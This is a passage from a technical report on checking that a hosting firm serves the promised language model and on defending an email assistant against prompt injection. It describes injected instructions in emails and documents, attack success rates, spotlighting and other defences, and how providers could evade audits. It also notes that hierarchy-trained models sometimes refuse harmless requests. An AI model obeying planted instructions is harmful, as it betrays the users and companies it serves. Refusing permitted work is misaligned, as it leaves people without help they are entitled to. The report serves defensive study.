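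These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates are almost equally likely. The model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often changing only the batch size altered the next token when the two texts had been identical up to that point. The rate was between 0.32% and 0.59%, depending on the model and the task. If every token carried the same independent risk, between 47% and 69% of 200-token replies would differ in at least one token.

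Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving systems vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. An exact match is then a fair test, but only if the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the firm. Otherwise, the verifier needs a method that tolerates small differences.

### Commitments to activations

One such method compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while processing text. The provider sends a compact record of some activations with each reply. This record is a commitment, because the provider cannot change it later to suit a different calculation. The verifier runs the model on the prompt and the finished reply, then checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to those in the record.

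Checking a reply is faster than generating it, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this often gives three to five times the throughput.

*TOPLOC* (2025) introduced a scheme of this kind that needs less than a thousandth of the storage of the full activations. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), it records the 128 largest activations from the final layer every 32 tokens and packs each set into 258 bytes, so a 320-token reply would need about 2.6 kilobytes.

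*TOPLOC* reports that the scheme detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single threshold for all models fails to detect minor changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently and distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly after two output tokens.

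In all these schemes, the record shows only that the promised model produces these activations when it processes the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, run the promised one over it once and send a valid record.

### Recomputing the choice of each token

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, closes most of this gap by checking how the software picked each token. At temperatures above zero, the choice involves random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should almost always pick the same token.

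The model gives every candidate token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The serving software adds T·gᵢ to each score, where T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number, and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier computes the same totals and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "Tuesday", 5.2 for "Wednesday" and 2.1 for "never". If the reply contains "Tuesday", the difference is 0. "Wednesday" gives a difference of 0.1, which rounding could explain. "Never" gives 3.2, which suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold by testing machines known to be running the correct model and settings.

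In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the probability that an altered system scores as more suspicious than an honest one. Token-DiFR could also detect a wrong temperature, the setting that Su and colleagues' proposed descriptor omits. Small changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different GPUs. With one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between two types of GPU.

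The provider does almost no extra work, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt, the seed and a GPU. Sampling at temperature zero isn't random, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Anyone can then check a provider of an open-weight model without the provider's help, as Karvonen and colleagues did in a small study of firms serving a Llama model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. A server could use one to prove that a given reply to a given prompt came from the model that matches a published cryptographic commitment. The verifier does not need the weights, so the method could also work for secret models.

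*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the same kind of statement but does not hide everything. It replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so that every step has exactly one correct result. The prover then runs the model, commits to all the intermediate numbers and expresses the calculation as equations between them. A long text produces roughly 600 billion such numbers, too many for a verifier to check one by one, so the system encodes them as polynomials and checks those at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail the check. Solberg puts the chance of error in any round of the check at 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹.

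Exact arithmetic changes the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary version on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the ordinary versions' scores. The host has to serve the whole-number version to customers, so a company would need to assess that version before approving it.

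Sable's proofs reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. This does no harm if the weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights and handles a much larger model. But Solberg points out that its default proof covers only one token, the most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. It also does not check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

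Other systems save time by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations but reveals only those along a path through the network. This takes milliseconds, but each check covers a tiny part of the calculation, so it gives much weaker assurance.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and proves random samples of the calculation, allowing for rounding. Song argues that proofs based on a whole-number version of the model reject honest providers who serve the ordinary version, because the two sometimes give different results.

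The amount of sampling needed depends on how much cheating the company will tolerate. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default tolerates any σ below 0.5, so a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. At σ = 0.5, taking 105 samples from each of three categories of work reduces the chance to 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The target is this strict because a dishonest provider could make an enormous number of attempts and submit only one that passes. Lowering the limit to 0.1 takes 691 samples from each category and about 6.6 times the computation.

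The table compares published figures for the resources each system uses. zkLLM, from 2024, is an earlier system for full proofs. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB |
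| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2, 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s for one response | 8 MiB |

Full proofs have become much faster to produce. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Solberg's direct comparison shows a smaller gap than that estimate implies, with zkLLM taking 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Even so, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.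 Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

### The email assistant's options

The company cannot install most of these protections itself. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. The company therefore has to ask for these protections before it signs a contract.

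If the hosting firm offers protected GPUs, attestation is the cheapest way to verify which model handles every email. The company would have to trust the chipmakers, accept the risk of physical tampering and approve each new software image.

With recomputation, the company doesn't have to trust the firm's hardware, and it can use this method because the model's weights are public. The company would rent a GPU from someone else and rerun a random sample of replies, chosen after the firm has sent them. The sample has to be large enough to detect occasional cheating. If the firm swaps the model for 1% of requests, a sample of 100 replies has only a 63% chance of including any affected reply, and a single short reply may not be enough to detect the swap. The second host would also see the sampled emails, unless it too offers a protected machine.

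Full proofs would give the strongest evidence, but Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens would cost 6.4 cents. If each of the assistant's 10,000 daily emails were that long, proofs would cost $640 a day, keep about 11 GPUs running around the clock and take up 1.4 terabytes of storage. Proving one reply in a hundred would cost $6.40 a day but would have the same sampling problem as recomputation. The firm would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model.

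For this assistant, attestation with occasional recomputation is the more practical choice. Attestation applies to every request but depends on the firm's hardware, so the company also recomputes a sample of the answers on a machine the firm never touches. If the firm refuses to provide attestation or share its seeds, the company can still learn something about which model is running from the answers it gives.

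## Checking a hosted model through its answers

A customer without attestation reports or shared seeds can still send the service prompts and study its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as comparing two probability distributions. The promised model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, P_spec(y|x). The service gives it a probability P_actual(y|x), which the customer can observe only through samples. The two distributions match for every prompt if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider may instead be running a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version (one with extra training) or an unrelated model.

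Comparing answers word for word is unreliable, for the reasons given in the previous section. When Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several commercial services and to local copies of the same models at temperature zero, no pair of answers matched exactly. An auditor therefore has to test for differences larger than chance would produce. The test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest services it flags, and its detection rate is the share of altered services it flags. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than flagging services at random.

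### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports the audit of 31 Llama endpoints described in the first section. The paper's test has five steps.

1. Choose 25 prompts. Each contains a short passage from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, and asks the model to continue it.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a trusted copy of the model, at the same temperature and with at most 50 tokens each.
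3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Combine these counts into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. Work out how large the MMD would be by chance, for example by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times. Flag the service if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Let z and z′ be answers from the trusted copy, w and w′ answers from the service, and k the similarity of a pair. Then

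MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)],

where E means the average. In words, the formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same model, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Suppose answers within each group agree at 20 positions on average, but answers from different groups agree at only 14. The MMD is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

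With 250 answers from each side and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across compressed models and models whose text carried a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test detected every swap except some between closely related models. It distinguished the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

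The customer needs only text from the service and samples from a reference. If the model's weights are secret, the reference can be the same service at an earlier date. The test then shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was running the right model to begin with.

For the commercial audit, Gao and colleagues accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each Llama model and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test ten times. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the 11 flagged endpoints differed greatly from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

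### Ranking each answer against the promised model

Asking the same question ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider could notice it and send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from ordinary conversations.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and generates 100 answers with a local copy of the promised model. At each position in every answer, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so less likely tokens raise the score.

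The auditor next finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73. When both sides run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth of the range. The auditor measures the departure from this pattern with a standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, and flags the service if a departure that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

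The auditor needs the model's weights to compute the ranks but does not need the provider's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues note that the auditor does not need the provider's random seed either.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might substitute any share of its answers, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was between 39% and 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for the MMD test with the same number of requests. For 8-bit copies, it was 5% for two of the models and 13% for the third, so their method was almost useless. Hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety restrictions were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that uses knowledge of the method to choose which requests to divert.

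### Identifying a model from its replies

Fingerprinting identifies which known model a service most resembles. The simplest method is to ask the model its name, but Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that many models can't give it correctly. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Such mistakes often arise because developers train a model on another model's output.

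LLMmap instead sends the model eight fixed questions. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, whatever its system prompt or temperature. Their candidates included questions about the model's maker, ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages. A program turns the questions and replies into lists of numbers, and a small neural network compares the result with known models. They trained the network on simulated applications with many system prompts and settings, then tested it on settings left out of training.

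LLMmap identified the correct version from 42 candidates 95.3% of the time, and three questions were enough to reach 90% accuracy. For models added to the database after training, a variant of the method was right 81.2% of the time. If a customer treats any result other than the advertised model as evidence of substitution, these figures imply false alarms for about 5% and 19% of honest services, respectively. The customer doesn't need access to any model's weights or control over the settings.

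A fingerprint has to stay the same when prompts and settings change, so it may also stay the same after changes that the customer wants to detect. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with a fine-tuned version from another company. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap in a harder trial, tracing 22 modified models to the models they came from, and LLMmap ranked the correct original first in only five cases.

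### Substitutes that escape detection

Cai and colleagues tested several of these approaches against a provider that tries to avoid detection. Compressed models were the hardest to detect. Classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although the same type of classifier had earlier separated unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. Questions about identity could reveal a model's family and developer, but questions about its size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks were little better at detecting compression, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

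The MMD test also did badly on 8-bit copies. For the smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected from random flagging. This is hard to reconcile with the strong results Gao and colleagues reported for 8-bit models. The discrepancy may be because Cai and colleagues used the shuffling method to judge how large a difference could arise by chance. Gao and colleagues warned that shuffling can reduce detection, and in their main experiments they drew fresh samples from the trusted copy instead.

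A provider can evade the MMD test by mixing answers from the promised model with answers from a substitute, even when the test would detect a full substitution. Cai and colleagues tried this with larger models whose 8-bit copies the test could detect. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the promised model, which defeats both benchmarks and questions about identity.

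Log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, give a stronger signal because they change even when the chosen words do not. The auditor compares them with figures from a local copy, allowing for small differences between machines. But the provider decides whether to return them, and in March 2025 four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none. Cai and colleagues regard attestation as the most robust solution. In their test on one H100, the protected environment reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

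### Faults without substitution

A difference in the answers does not show what caused it. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's hosting service, the MMD test flagged it in every trial, and the rank-based test in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one place, so a position-by-position comparison found differences almost everywhere. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

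That fault was trivial, but the tests can also miss a serious one. Anthropic's caching bug, described in the first section, made its coding assistant worse without any change to the model. An audit of single questions would not have revealed it, because the bug affected sessions that had been left idle for a long time, and single questions never create those.

### Honest changes of settings

A provider can also deliberately change a model's answers for legitimate reasons, such as by adding a default system prompt, discouraging repetition or switching off reasoning to save time. Zhou and colleagues define a faithful service as one whose answers stay within a distance ε of the contracted model's answers and whose bill matches the published price. But a legitimate change of settings can alter the answers more than dishonestly substituting another model does.

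*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing audit methods on coding agents, systems in which a model reads, edits and runs code. It ran the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use and audited each with all six methods. Every method wrongly accused the provider in at least one configuration. With reasoning switched off, the MMD test, the rank-based test and IRIS rejected the honest service every time. IRIS, a method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), asks the model for random output.

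Collecting more answers makes false alarms more likely when the answers differ from the reference for an innocent reason, because a larger sample makes the test more certain of the difference. When Lu and colleagues compared agents' behaviour with the default configuration alone, false alarms rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they increased the audit from one batch of tasks to four.

A wider tolerance does not help either. Lu and colleagues found the smallest tolerance that let every honest configuration pass. At that tolerance, the check missed three altered copies of the model, one of them a 4-bit version, because three of the honest configurations differed from the default by more than any of these copies did. It caught only 26.3% of all substitutes.

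### Looking for a few odd answers

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for whether a provider is secretly sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The test starts from the premise that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and makes a few look odd.

The auditor runs a local copy of the promised model over each answer and measures how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. Let s be a token's surprise, H the average surprise the model expects at that position, and σ² the variance. The score for an answer is

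z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

with both sums taken over its tokens. A typical answer scores near zero, and one with many unexpected tokens scores high. The auditor then recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

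To decide what count is too high, the auditor runs the promised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

The test's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% on 26 honest commercial endpoints whose settings the auditors did not know. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, not counting two to eight minutes of GPU time. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that promised Qwen3.8-27B but sent 10% of the 200 requests to another model. Short requests had fixed settings and a limit of 30 tokens per answer, while ordinary requests used the provider's default settings and a limit of 400 tokens.

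| Substitute | Detected, short requests | Detected, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, an older release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| The same release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 100% | 100% |

After the researchers raised the thresholds of the MMD and rank-based tests to allow for the same honest configurations, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison on short requests. API-TAIL did much better, but the second row shows a serious gap. The detection rate in that row stayed at zero when the researchers doubled the number of ordinary requests to 400, and it was only 7% when the provider substituted a quarter of the answers.

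### Making the permitted settings part of the claim

CertClaim, the method Lu and colleagues propose, starts with a list of the configurations an honest provider may use. They call this list a deployment contract, although the auditor can compile it from public documents. The list covers sampling settings, reasoning modes, system prompts and official low-precision copies. The audit then has four steps.

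1. **Calibrate.** The auditor runs the promised model on coding tasks in every listed configuration. For a model with secret weights, the developer's own service supplies the reference.
2. **Collect evidence.** The service performs similar tasks through software that the auditor controls. The auditor records, for example, the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, and how many calls it makes. Separate questions, including a version of the rank-based test, provide further evidence.
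3. **Compare.** For each configuration and type of evidence, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this unusual if an honest provider were using that configuration.
4. **Decide.** The auditor rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out every configuration on the list.

For a configuration g, the combined p-value is

p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × the smallest p-value for g},

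where E is the number of separate question sets. The p-values from the coding tasks count as one, after a joint calculation. Multiplying by 1 + E corrects for having several chances to find something unusual. Suppose there are two question sets, so the multiplier is 3. If the smallest p-value is 0.001 for the configuration with reasoning on and 0.03 with it off, the combined values are 0.003 and 0.09. The second exceeds 0.05, so the claim stands: an honest provider with reasoning switched off could have produced this evidence.

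The auditor must combine the evidence within each configuration before comparing configurations. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by resembling one permitted configuration in its coding behaviour and another in its answers to questions. When a provider served the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in a permitted configuration, CertClaim detected it every time, compared with 66.7% of the time when each type of evidence could match a different configuration.

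Lu and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however large the audit. The proof assumes that the provider uses one listed configuration throughout, so the limit doesn't cover an honest provider with an unlisted setting.

The tests used 44 models, eight of which served as the promised model, and about 37,000 agent runs, grouped into 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. In the table, a method passes a combination if its measured false-alarm rate is statistically compatible with 5%. The last column gives the average share of substitutes each method detects when adjusted to a 1% false-alarm rate.

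| Method | Combinations passed | Substitutes detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 1 of 18 | 11.1% |
| Rank-based test | 0 of 13 | 2.9% |
| LLMmap | 11 of 18 | 32.2% |
| CertClaim | 18 of 18 | 97.0% |

The rank-based test has fewer combinations because it needs the weights. The standard for passing is fairly generous, and CertClaim passed one combination with a measured rate of 7.1%. The comparison also puts the older tests at a disadvantage, because their designers assumed the customer controls the settings. When Lu and colleagues calibrated the older tests on the full list of configurations, most of the false alarms disappeared, but each test still missed at least one substitute.

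CertClaim often missed models made by averaging the promised model's weights with those of a closely related model. When a provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, one batch of tasks detected this in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the promised model. The separate questions don't look like normal coding work, so a provider could recognise them and answer them with the real model. When it did this for half of the rank-based questions, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15%.

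The coding tasks themselves can reveal an audit. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits built from real issues in the same software projects as other users' requests.

### A signal in the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's full reasoning but show a short summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUMMARK, a method that puts a watermark in that summary. The provider must cooperate at the start, but the auditor can then check the service from its public output.

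For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, that makes its summaries use the chosen tokens more often. The provider switches on the adapter only when the model writes a summary, so the answer itself carries no watermark. To check a summary, the auditor counts the chosen tokens, C, and computes

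Z = (C − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine summaries contain 110 chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 70 has a score of −5, which suggests that a different model wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the average detection rate was 99.9% for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for programming. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. The watermark barely changed accuracy on the mathematics questions.

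SUMMARK treats a compressed copy as the same model with different settings, but its test often flags the copy anyway. The test flagged more than 95% of summaries from the 8-bit copy of the largest model, and between 4% and 45% of those from the 8-bit copy of the smallest, depending on the subject. It would therefore raise false alarms for customers who accept compression and would not reliably detect it for those who forbid it.

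Translating the summary into another language and back also weakened the signal, reducing average detection to 79%, though shuffling sentences or deleting a few words had almost no effect. In the hardest case, a substitute model trained to imitate genuine summaries passed as the promised model 62.9% of the time. The check also cannot verify which model wrote the answer if the provider produces the answer and summary separately, since a cheaper model could write the answer and the promised model the summary.

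### What the email assistant's company can learn

The company can download the promised model, so it can use any of the tests that need a local copy. API-TAIL suits the company best because it needs only 200 ordinary requests and does not require knowing the hosting firm's exact settings. The company can use routine emails as prompts, which gives the firm little reason to treat the test requests differently from others. CertClaim would need new tasks and fresh calibration because Lu and colleagues designed it for coding agents.

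A weekly audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest firm two or three times a year. After an alarm, the company should ask what has changed and repeat the test before it accuses anyone. A pass is also weak evidence. The results for Qwen suggest that an audit could miss a firm sending 10% of the assistant's traffic, or 1,000 emails a day, to an older release of the same model. Because of the limit on random testing described in the second section, an audit of 200 requests would also almost certainly miss an alteration that rarely affects an answer.

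## Marking untrusted input so the model does not obey it

The email assistant reads text from strangers, and the approved model may follow instructions in that text even if every identity check passes. Input isolation, the second control, starts with a list of the assistant's untrusted inputs.

### What others can manipulate

| Input | In the email assistant | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The sender's name, subject line and body of every incoming email | Anyone who knows the address |
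| Attachments | Contracts, invoices, screenshots | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages | None at present, because the assistant has no browser | Any site owner, if the company adds one |
| Tool results | Mailbox search results, calendar titles and descriptions | Anyone who sends an email or an invitation |
| Stored memory | Old threads in the retrieval collection, and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions | Past correspondents |
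| Settings | An employee's signature, preferred tone or standing requests | The employee, or a thief using the employee's account |

OWASP's *Input threats* points out that instructions can be embedded in images, audio or a document's metadata, where an employee would not see them. The assistant's notes to itself also count as untrusted, because an email may have influenced them.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

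SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website looks up customers by name and pastes whatever a visitor types into the command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank where the name belongs and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value for the blank.

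*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) describes a much older case of the same flaw. Early payphone networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls by playing a particular tone into the handset. Engineers eventually fixed this by giving the control signals their own channel.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the chat template's markers. Training can teach the model to treat the text after a marker differently, but no separate mechanism makes it do so.

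For this reason David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection and instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged user tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises readers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

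The model still decides what to do under all the methods below. They try either to make it less likely to follow instructions in untrusted input or to stop those instructions from reaching it.

### Spotlighting

In spotlighting, developers change how outside text looks and explain the change to the model in the system prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024).

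- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the email. The system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the two symbols.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, so that the model receives "Can^we^meet^on^Tuesday".
- **Encoding** converts the whole email into a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which capable models can read.

The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to summarise them without protection, it followed the instruction in 50% to 60% of cases. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. When the model had to answer questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

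Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can type them too.

A demand for an odd keyword is easy to score, but it is unlike anything a user would want. A real attacker might ask the email assistant for something close to its normal work, such as sending a document to a new address.

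Google later tried spotlighting on email, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which made the model less likely to recognise the text as an instruction. Spotlighting was originally explained as showing the model where the text came from. If Google is right, the protection depends on how the tokenizer splits words. Google expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

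### Structured prompts with reserved separators

Chen and colleagues accept the comparison with SQL and try to build the equivalent of a parameterised query. Their system, StruQ, has three parts.

1. The application supplies its instruction and the outside text separately, and software joins them with special tokens reserved for that purpose.
2. A filter removes anything in the outside text that imitates those separators.
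3. Training teaches the model to follow instructions before the separator and ignore any that come after it. The training data include ordinary requests and requests with an extra instruction planted in the data.

In tests of StruQ on Llama and Mistral models, every type of handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss in answer quality. Automatically generated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% for attacks that another language model had written and refined, and from 97% to 58% for attacks optimised with access to the model's weights.

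The last result supports David C's argument. A parameterised query would have blocked those attacks entirely, because the database enforces the separation, whereas StruQ relies on what the model has learned. The result also matters for the email assistant, because anyone can download the model's weights and prepare an attack against them.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that separators are unreliable if the model was never trained to respect them. The email assistant's company therefore can't get StruQ's protection just by editing its prompts. It could train its open-weight model to respect separators, but it would then have to test the new model, add it to the manifest and get the hosting firm to agree to run it.

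### Training on an instruction hierarchy

StruQ divides text into instructions and data. An instruction hierarchy extends this idea to several levels of trust. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and the correct answer followed them all. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. The trained model resisted attacks better in every evaluation, including kinds of attack absent from the training data,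 but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B be the set of replies that the instructions read so far allow, and C the set that the next instruction allows. Working from the most trusted instruction to the least,

new B = B ∩ C, if at least one reply belongs to both sets; otherwise B stays the same.

Suppose the company's system prompt forbids promising discounts, and the employee asks for a reply in French. B then contains French replies that promise no discount. If the customer's email contains an instruction to confirm a 20% discount, no reply in B follows it, so the rule discards the instruction.

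If the company applied the formula literally to email, the model would obey an instruction to copy the reply to an unfamiliar address, because that instruction does not conflict with the ban on discounts or the request for French. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to ignore all instructions in tool results.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against a second model that kept looking for instructions that would make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program, rather than another language model, checked each answer.

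| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

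The perfect score on the fixed set does not mean the model is immune. The human attackers could revise their attempts, and made about 52 per task against the trained model. But they were attacking simple rules, such as keeping a password secret, so their success rate doesn't directly predict how often a malicious email would work.

Extra reminders in the prompt became less useful once the model had this training. Repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text had helped the original GPT-5-Mini with little loss of capability. With the trained version, such reminders added little resistance while reducing capability more, and some lowered resistance.

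Other researchers are less confident in the hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models often failed to follow it, and says that a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), an earlier test of the hierarchy called IHEval uses prewritten tool calls and results, so it does not show how a model behaves when it chooses and runs its own tools.

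### Detectors and the NotInject test

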